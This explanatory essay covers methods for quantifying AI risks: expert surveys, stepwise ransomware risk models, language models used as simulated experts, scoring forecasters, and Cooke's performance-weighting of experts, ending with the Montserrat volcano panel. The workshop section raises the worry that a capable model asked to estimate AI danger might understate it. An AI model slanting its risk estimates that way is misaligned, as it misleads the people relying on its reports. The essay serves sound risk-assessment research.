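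Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a catastrophe at 5% and one puts it at 90%, the mean is 13.5%, a figure none of them gave. The panel disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

Comparisons between risks are even less reliable, because different people rated different risks. If governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities would fall to 12%, the same as for environmental harm. But the 34 people who rated environmental harm may be more worried in general than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities. According to the study, experts may be especially concerned about their own fields. The study's data are public, so an analyst could check for this by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

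The survey also ranked risks by concern, asking all 272 experts to name up to three risks that most concerned them, whether or not they knew the field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing them. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came eighth, compared with twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may stand out more to them, or that the severity scale misses some of what they care about. The two rankings differ in both the question and the people answering it, so the results don't establish which explanation is right.

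Forecasters with proven records might also have given lower numbers. Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, often assign much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do, according to research the study cites. Earlier tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with the study's.

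### Splitting a risk into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a narrower question. They choose one scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small firms with ransomware, and divide its risk into parts:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year. They get into a firm's network in 50% of attempts, spread through it in 40% of those cases, and lock the files and get paid in half of the cases where they spread. One attempt in ten therefore succeeds, or 20 a year. At $200,000 per successful attack, the expected harm is $4 million a year.

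The researchers first estimate each part assuming that attackers get no useful help from AI. They base this baseline on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews it. To test one reviewer, they planted false values for three of twelve probabilities, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors.

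The next step is to estimate the effect of AI, which they call uplift. For each part, experts estimate what its value would be if attackers had a model of a given ability, defined by a benchmark task. For instance, an expert might assume that a certain hacking puzzle is the hardest one the model can reliably solve, and then estimate how often a criminal group using that model would break into a small firm. Answers at about five levels give a curve relating benchmark performance to risk. When a new model comes out, an analyst can test it and read its estimated risk off the curve without consulting the experts again.

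The elicitation follows the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and make private estimates. They then discuss their reasons as a group and make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the final answers. Each estimate has four parts: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts choose their own confidence level because this appears to reduce overconfidence.

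To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all, and samples a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges. This produces a spread of possible annual losses. Because each draw uses only one expert's answers, a person's pessimism about break-ins stays paired with the same person's view of damage.

### Replacing judgment one step at a time

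A direct judgment about a whole risk is hard to improve with partial data. For example, an analyst who has records of how often intruders spread through a network can't work out from them how to change a 21% probability of catastrophe. In a model that breaks the risk into steps, the analyst can use the same records to revise the estimate for that one step.

In the invented example, suppose the experts' 40% estimate for spreading through a network counts as ten observed attempts, four of them successful. Security logs then record 20 successes in 100 attempts. Combining the two gives 24 successes in 110 attempts, or 21.8%. The data weight is 100/110, or about 91%. With the experts' other estimates unchanged, expected harm falls from $4 million to about $2.2 million.

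Murray and colleagues represent uncertain probabilities with beta distributions, partly because these distributions allow this kind of updating. So far, incident reports mainly inform their baseline. They consider reports of AI-assisted attacks too scarce for robust analysis and not necessarily informative about newer models, so they base their uplift estimates on benchmarks and judgment. They expect to add incident data as it accumulates.

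### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of them, in which a fairly capable criminal group breaks into a small firm through its public-facing software, encrypts its data and threatens to publish it. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. The model had ten factors and five ability levels, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a rationale, over two rounds. To save work, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

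The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for the probability that a step succeeds. For quantities, the spread also grew with the ability of the imagined model. Estimates of quantities vary more partly because they have no fixed ceiling like the 100% limit on probabilities. But the wide spread also shows that more data on quantities would help most. For example, a study of how many criminals take up AI tools might narrow the final estimate more than another hacking benchmark.

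The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. It measures deference to the group and is weak evidence of accuracy, because an expert who confidently disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who is right.

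Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every ability level. On a panel of nine, one such answer makes up a ninth of the result.

Across all nine risk models, the estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven scenarios. Eight of the risk models used simulated experts for their uplift figures, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The team defined "state of the art" as an AI model that solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Much stronger AI models have come out since. The curves can account for that progress up to the hardest task on each benchmark, but the experts gave no estimates beyond that point.

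### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels would have needed many months to work through nine models with dozens of factors, so Murray and colleagues gave most of the work to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. They had it answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked all the uplift figures for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, where human estimates were available, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the expected harm would be 2.7% of the human figure. The actual totals differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

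The simulated experts also contradicted themselves by sometimes predicting less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. They agreed with one another more than the humans did, which may just mean that five characters played by one model don't give independent opinions.

Nobody has checked the human panel's estimates against real attacks, so this comparison doesn't show which panel was right. In earlier tests that Murray and colleagues describe, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups, so the human groups also differed from each other. The factor-of-ten gap could easily change the ranking of risks, because the size of the simulated panel's error depends on how much a scenario relies on quantities. The gap would matter less if the simulated panel were too low by the same factor everywhere.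 Simulated answers are probably most useful for finding the factors that deserve a human panel's time.

### Objections from the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. Murray co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from inside the project.

One complaint was that most models treat their parts as independent. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships is hardly practical, but ignoring them can cause large errors. If half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time, the average success rate is 50% at each step. Multiplying these averages gives 12.5%, but the true share of attacks that succeed is 26%, because the skilled attackers are more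 likely to get through every step.

Murray's team partly guards against this by asking for each step's probability given that the attacker has passed the one before. An expert who reasoned perfectly would answer 50%, 68% and 76% in this example, which multiply to 26%, but that adjustment is hard to make in one's head. The models also estimate an attack's chance of success separately from the number of criminals who try it. If AI makes an attack twice as likely to work, more criminals will probably try it.

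Several participants doubted that more detail helps when data are poor. A long list of steps, each with a precise number, can look more accurate than it is. It also leaves out routes that nobody thought to list, so the workshop paper suggests reading many of these results as lower bounds. Static models also miss defenders' reactions. They assume the same defences all year, but a firm that sees a new kind of attack in March may well have closed the gap by June.

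Workshop participants were also wary of simulated experts because a language model that estimates the danger of language models is part of what is being studied. A capable model might have an incentive to understate the danger, or it might repeat its training data. Some participants still wanted to test the idea seriously, because few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

The most basic objection was that these models can't be checked against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. The workshop paper answers that models can be useful without being exact. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order, which is all a ranking needs. That's a fair defence if the models rest on different assumptions, but if both make the same mistake, their agreement is very weak evidence that the ranking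 is right.

### Whether AI forecasters can be scored

Direct surveys and stepwise models both depend on the accuracy of the people who answer. Early evidence on AI forecasters' accuracy mostly concerns their predictions of how fast AI improves.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity over the coming decades and about developments in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated how fast AI would progress. On four questions about AI performance, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of these questions was whether AI would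 reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which specialists put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. The institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reached a similar verdict in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most. Models reached 94% by September.

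These results are a good reason to doubt low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress, but they are weaker evidence about who forecasts well in general. Scores on mathematics tests and the revenues of AI companies tend to rise together, so someone who expected fast progress in 2025 would have done well on most of the questions, and their correct answers may all reflect that one belief.

A longer record should help to separate luck from skill. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts new questions to a standing group of experts every month and can score their forecasts as outcomes become known, though some outcomes won't be known soon. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports when respondents expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The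 median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Those dates could prove too late within a few years, but nobody will know for decades whether they are too early.

### From near-term accuracy to rare harms

Rare harms provide almost no opportunity to check forecasts against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster accepts the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, and another says 2%. If no catastrophe happens, the result favours the second forecaster by only 1.25 to 1. It would take about 14 independent risks with the same pair of forecasts, all passing without a catastrophe, to favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1. The panel's 24 risks are far from independent, so checking all of them in September 2030 would be a weaker test than checking 24 independent risks.

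For rarer events, the test barely distinguishes between estimates. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year and another at 1 in 10,000, ten years without a disaster are less than 1% more likely under the lower estimate. Yet the choice between them changes the expected harm tenfold, which could easily move the risk from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

Accuracy on near-term questions can help show who is good at judging the parts of a risk that resemble those questions. Someone who predicted benchmark scores well is probably a good source on what next year's models will be able to do. That record is much weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will use those models, how quickly firms will fix their software, or how large a ransom firms will pay, and poor estimates of these could make their forecast of harm badly wrong. The institute found no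 clear link between early accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, which is consistent with this, but a shortage of scored questions could also explain it.

Stepwise models avoid part of the problem because some of their parts change often enough to measure. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before studies that compare people's hacking performance with and without AI. An analyst could use the results as calibration questions to set performance weights for a cyber panel. These questions would be much more closely related to cyber risk than FrontierMath scores are.

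One of their ransomware models already makes a prediction of this sort. It implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of double-extortion attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for companies that track such groups to notice. The cause of any rise will be hard to establish, because AI models, attackers and defences will all have changed in the meantime. If there is no rise, the team will at least know which estimate to question first.

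## Weighting experts by measured accuracy: the evidence from 49 panels

Calibration questions help only if the analyst has a rule for turning experts' answers into weights. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known rule, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, as well as in the nuclear and volcanic panels already mentioned. Cooke has put the experts' answers and the true values online, so other researchers can check whether the weights improve on a simple average.

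### How the classical model scores experts

For each calibration question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the question is how often a chatbot leaks customer data, she might answer 2, 10 and 40 times per million conversations. Her percentiles divide the possible answers into four bands (below 2, 2 to 10, 10 to 40, and above 40), to which she assigns probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

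After N questions, the analyst works out s, the share of true values that fell in each of her bands, and measures how far s is from p. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula:

I(s|p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s|p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s|p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her statistical accuracy is the resulting p-value, the chance that an expert with perfect percentiles would do at least this badly by luck.

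Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in her four bands. Then I(s|p) is 0.044, the statistic is 0.89 and her statistical accuracy is 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer band. If another expert's true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten are outside ranges that should have missed only one. The statistic is then 15.0 and the accuracy is about 0.002.

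The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a background distribution. The background is usually uniform over a range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, plus 10% at each end. On a background range from 0 to 100, percentile values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the width, to 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to about 1.14. The score doesn't depend on whether an expert's ranges contain the true value, so an expert could score very high with absurdly narrow ranges.

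Multiplying the two scores removes most of that temptation:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff

| Expert | True values in each band | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight without a cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.457 | 50.5% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.445 | 49.2% |
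| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.14 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

B's narrower ranges make up for her lower accuracy, but C's ranges aren't nearly narrow enough to do the same. Within a panel, statistical accuracy often varies by a factor of ten thousand, while informativeness varies by only a factor of a few, so informativeness matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy.

With a cutoff of 0.05, C would get no weight. Cooke includes the cutoff because, mathematically, experts then do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cutoff, so the analyst tries several, scores each resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the best. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, although the others' percentiles still help to set the background range.

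An expert's accuracy score can fall when her estimates improve. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) start with an expert who has A's pattern and change four of her medians to equal the true values. Her accuracy score drops from 0.83 to 0.39, because a true value that equals the median counts in the band below it. Hanea and Nane advise readers not to take differences between two good scores seriously, but an expert who scores 0.83 gets about twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.39.

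### How often experts fail the test

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 panels from 2006 onwards, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if they were all well calibrated. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 of these panels, in which the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

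The inaccuracy of the chi-squared approximation with only ten questions doesn't explain the failures. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated well-calibrated experts answering ten independent questions, and only 2.9% scored below 0.05.

Panels score much better than their individual members. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of individual experts in older studies scored below 0.05, compared with 6.7% of pooled distributions, including equal-weight pools. Averaging helps because overconfident experts tend to give narrow ranges around different values, so their combined ranges cover more of the possibilities.

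### Linear, geometric and quantile averaging

That benefit depends on how the analyst averages. A linear pool averages the experts' probabilities for each possible value. A geometric pool takes the geometric mean of their probability densities and rescales the result. Quantile averaging separately averages the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles.

Colson and Cooke compare these rules using the numbers 0.01 and 0.99. The arithmetic mean, which a linear pool uses, is 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.0995, so in a geometric pool one expert who considers a value nearly impossible can almost rule it out. The harmonic mean, which corresponds to quantile averaging, is 0.0198.

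Averaging two experts' quantiles gives the harmonic mean of their densities at each percentile. If the first expert's density there is f, raising the cumulative probability by a small amount raises the value by that amount divided by f. The same holds for the second expert's density, g, so averaging their values averages 1/f and 1/g, and the combined density is 2/(1/f + 1/g). But the two experts may place the same percentile at different values, so the 0.0198 doesn't mean that quantile averaging gives one expert a veto.

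The main fault of quantile averaging is that it ignores disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains no value that either thought likely. A linear pool keeps both possibilities. Quantile averages had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels and below 0.001 in nine.

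Averaging only the experts' best guesses has the same fault. In a US study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight linear pools were both close to 200.

For a ranking by expected harm, the choice between linear pooling and quantile averaging matters less than these failures suggest, because both give a mean equal to the average of the experts' means (about 5.5 in the two-expert example). But quantile averaging would make the rank distributions too narrow. It would also make an expert prior too strong, so incident data would take too long to correct it.

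### Tests on questions held back

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 panels when Colson and Cooke scored both on the calibration questions used to set the weights. That test is too easy, because the weights were chosen to suit those questions. Scoring both on the questions the panel was convened to answer would be better, but those answers won't be known soon. Researchers therefore hold back some of the calibration questions, set the weights using the rest, and score both methods on the ones they held back.

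Their main test uses 80% of a panel's questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the pools, and repeats this for every possible split. Ten questions allow 45 splits. For each panel, they divide the average combined score (accuracy times informativeness) under performance weights by the average under equal weights. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 0.001. In the larger set, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49 panels, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

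Performance weights beat equal weights because their distributions were narrower, not because they were more statistically accurate. Their statistical accuracy on the held-back questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In the 33-panel study, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights when at least half of the questions were used to set the weights, so their 90% ranges were roughly half as long.

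The 42 wins therefore depend on a score in which narrower ranges can offset a small loss of accuracy. Narrower ranges help someone who has to separate twenty AI failure modes whose rank distributions overlap. But a regulator whose main worry is missing a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of the equal-weight pool.

Cooke and colleagues also compared point predictions. They found that the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equal-weight pool. They call these reductions in error of 65% and 46%, but the correct figures are 39% and 32%. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that performance weights reduced the equal-weight pool's error by only about 12%, and that comparison seems to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Most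 of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their distributions, which requires no calibration questions.

Results also vary widely between panels. On a panel about errors by flight crews, the ratio of combined scores was 7.5. On one about the effectiveness of surgery, it was 0.44, even though performance weights had looked better on the questions used to set them. An analyst therefore needs the held-back test to tell whether performance weights help on her panel.

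The quality of the best expert explains much of the difference. When that person's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, the typical ratio was 2.1, and otherwise it was 1.2. Performance weighting seems to work largely by finding one very good expert, but it doesn't always pick the same one when the calibration questions change. On a panel about ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, researchers calculated weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%.

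### Whether accuracy persists

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts could be mostly luck. For example, one person could have been tired, or the questions could have happened to suit another. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to invented experts, so "scrambled expert 1" might get Alice's answer to the first question and Bob's to the second. They did this 1,000 times for each panel.

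Average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled results in 20 of the 49 panels. If the differences between experts were luck, that should happen in only two or three. Scrambling lowers the average because it mixes a careful expert's answers with those of overconfident colleagues, and a few bad misses are enough to make a score very low. The study estimates that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

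The scrambled panels are strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at the task. Even so, performance weights can do worse than equal weights if ten questions are too few to measure the differences in skill well. The result therefore doesn't refute the idea that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Testing whether the weights capture the differences in skill requires the held-back questions.

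Even so, the persistence of experts' accuracy was measured only on questions of one kind, usually answered in one sitting. It may partly reflect a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges rather than knowledge of the subject. That habit would probably carry over to target questions in the same format, but perhaps not to a different task.

### The case for equal weights

The first published test on held-back questions was less favourable to performance weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others and scored both pools on the missing one. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, and they would win at least that many about 21% of the time if the methods were equally good. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it was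 no longer significant when they extended the test to 40 studies.

Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times in ten. One expert says the probability of heads is 0.8 and the other says 0.2. Both probabilities fit the ten tosses equally well, so each expert gets half the weight and the pooled probability is 0.5, which is correct. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's probability fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's. The pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68, leaving 0.32 for the tail the pool has to predict. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is.

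The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics, because a rule whose weights move from 1:1 to 4:1 over a single toss will sometimes reflect noise. Holding back 20% of the questions doesn't remove the bias either, since removing two tails would move the weights to 16:1. Performance weights won in 42 of the 49 panels despite some bias against them, which makes the result more impressive.

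Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's calculations. For a panel on space debris, they calculated a combined score of 0.000006 for performance weights, while the published figure is 0.25. He could not tell which panel they had used in six of their 28 studies. Lin and Cheng may have dropped some questions and experts, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Until somebody reconciles the figures, Lin and Cheng's results are weak evidence for either side.

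Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Cooke invented it and co-wrote both of the large tests. The code for those tests came from Justin Eggstaff, whose co-author Thomas Mazzuchi also co-wrote the 49-panel study. Such code is judged by whether it agrees with Cooke's own software. New panels run and scored by outsiders would be more convincing than another analysis of the same ones, though these ties don't make the results wrong, and the data are public.

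### Tests by other researchers

In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tested the method on 58 people in eight groups, who answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Equal weights and most versions of performance weights had the same median accuracy, 0.36. The best version of performance weights raised informativeness from 1.14 to 1.68. This matches the pattern in Cooke's data, although the test held back no questions for validation. Hemming and colleagues warn that performance weights do not guarantee improvement.

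Which method performs best can depend on the score used. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) re-examined 45 panels from the Delft database using the log score, which is higher when an expert placed more probability density at the true value. Their method treats the experts' percentiles as data in a Bayesian model that can group experts who reason alike, so that a large group doesn't dominate. It uses no calibration questions, and by the log score it beat both equal weights and the classical model. Like Cooke, however, they were testing their own method.

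*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* also used the log score, but its panel of three experts was too small to settle which method is best. Performance weights and equal weights scored about the same, and a distribution the experts agreed on in discussion scored better than both.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that performance weights help most when experts differ widely in accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses language models as the experts. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, with the clearest advantage when the pool included unreliable models, but equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which combines inflation forecasts, uses equal weights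 as a benchmark because they are hard to beat in practice. Professional inflation forecasters may be fairly similar in accuracy, whereas the experts on Cooke's panels differ enormously.

The most serious recent criticism is that the calibration test assumes questions are independent. If five questions are about crime in five regions, a single unexpected rise across all of them can make an expert miss all five. In simulations with strongly related questions, Calleo found that the test wrongly rejected 14% of well-calibrated experts with 10 questions, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. Adding questions makes the problem worse because the test counts the same surprise again for each one.

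Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the table of three experts were equivalent to only five, C's accuracy would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, just above a cutoff of 0.05, and A's accuracy would be about 16 times C's instead of about 460 times. The order by accuracy would stay the same, but B would get more weight than A because B's narrower ranges would more than make up for her lower accuracy. C would get about 5% of the weight instead of 0.2%.

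On this evidence, an analyst should start from an equal-weight linear pool and switch to performance weights only if they also do better on calibration questions that weren't used to set them. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice for a panel where performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. The check takes little extra work once the calibration questions exist.

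### Calibration questions for AI risks

Writing the questions takes the most work. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the Great Barrier Reef closely. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, more than the eight to ten that Cooke originally advised. Cooke and colleagues say that qualified analysts are even harder to find than questions.

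The best calibration questions ask for predictions in the same field as the target questions. Unpublished past results from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are acceptable. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. For a panel that will estimate how often AI systems fail and how much harm they do, questions might look like these invented examples:

| Target question | Close calibration question | Poor calibration question |
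| --- | --- | --- |
| How many times per million conversations do chatbots leak customer data? | How many leaks will auditors find in next month's sample of 2 million conversations at a named bank? | How many people will use chatbots next year? |
| What share of prompt injections get past an assistant's defences? | How many of 2,000 attacks will succeed in a security test next month? | What will the best model score on a new mathematics test? |
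| How much does a harmful wrong answer cost a company? | What was the average payout in an insurer's unpublished claims last year? | How much will AI companies earn next year? |

The close questions require the same knowledge as the target questions: how companies deploy these systems, how well defences work in practice, and how much damage failures cause. The poor questions resemble those in most of the AI forecasts scored so far, and answering them well would be weak evidence of good judgment about harm.

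The calibration questions should also match the format of the targets, so if the targets are rates with percentiles, the questions should ask for rates with percentiles. Hanea and Nane cite research in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Yes-or-no questions, which are common in forecasting contests, don't fit the standard version of the classical model, and scoring experts reliably with them would take many more questions.

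Rare failures cause another problem because the answer is often zero. An expert who expects no incidents may want to give zero as both her 5th percentile and her median, which the model doesn't allow. In the reef study, two of the 13 questions had this problem, and adjusting them raised the median accuracy of most pools from 0.36 to above 0.53. It is safer to ask about enough exposure that the count should be well above zero, for example 2 million conversations instead of 2,000.

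An analyst should spread the questions over several companies, models and types of evidence. If all the questions were about how many reports of each kind one incident database will add next quarter, a single popular model with a serious flaw, or a change in how the database collects reports, would affect many of the answers together. Calleo shows that when every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they are worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many there are. Questions about report counts would also reward experts for predicting what gets reported, which may differ from what happens.

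When a failure mode is new, analysts have to test experts with questions about similar ones. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on a parasite that had only just appeared in one species of oyster, where the analysts asked about related combinations of parasite and oyster. If the risk is that someone poisons an AI assistant's memory, an analyst could ask about other ways of planting false material, such as hidden instructions in web pages or shared documents. Hemming and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much a calibration question can differ from the target question before it stops predicting how well experts will answer the target. Without closely related questions, analysts have little reason to weight the experts on an AI panel unequally.

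## Volcanoes: repeated expert forecasts checked against eruptions

A panel that forecasts the same hazard every few months can soon be checked against its own earlier forecasts, which is a better test than calibration questions. One such panel worked for many years on the island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years. The worst danger there is a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash that kills almost anyone in its path. One flow killed 19 people in June 1997. The island's population fell from about 12,000 before the eruption to just over 4,000 in 2014.

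### The Montserrat panel

In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for months, but the expected eruption never developed and the scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that this experience led to a proposal to use Cooke's classical model in the next crisis. The eruption on nearby Montserrat was the first volcanic emergency in which scientists used the model, and they began within weeks of the first explosions.

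In the first ten years, more than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the island's observatory, and nearly all of them took part in elicitations. Participants included local support staff, whose views would probably have been ignored in a traditional hierarchy. Each person answered semi-confidentially, so nobody had to defend an alarming estimate to politicians or reporters.

Formal risk assessments began in December 1997. A standing scientific committee took them over in 2003 and usually met every six months. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how members reviewed monitoring data, computer models and the behaviour of similar volcanoes, then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, usually over the next year. Analysts pooled the answers with performance weights and combined them with census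 data to simulate how many people might die. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives a typical question, in which experts estimated the probability that, given current conditions, the first significant development in the next year would be a return of flowing lava. The pooled answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

The committee kept its method the same from year to year so that officials could compare assessments. Consistent wording probably matters too. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, asked scientists at volcano observatories about eruption probabilities in several formats, and 71% of the 70 respondents gave answers that were inconsistent in some way.

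The weights came from a small set of calibration questions that the team wrote hurriedly in the first weeks. The questions tested reasoning about hazards more than scholarship. One asked what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and another asked what a well-known evacuation had cost. Under the standard formula, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall shows that this ratio falls to 174 if the analyst calculates the weights as if the test had half as many questions, and to 27 with a third as many.

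Calleo's correction for related questions uses the same arithmetic, but Aspinall used it because the people who commission an elicitation find milder weights easier to accept. Milder weights widen the pooled range, because the extreme answers of low-scoring experts count for more. Aspinall sees some merit in the wider range, since it gives a cautious picture of how much the group disagrees.

### How the forecasts scored

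Wadge and Aspinall reviewed the practice of 1997 to 2011 in a paper published in 2014, and their later summary reports a test of 110 forecasts. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The skill score then compares the panel with a baseline that always forecasts the event's overall frequency:

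skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and anyone who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. Aspinall gives the counts:

| Forecasts | Number | Better than the baseline | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 | 81% |
| Other | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| All | 110 | 84 | 76% |

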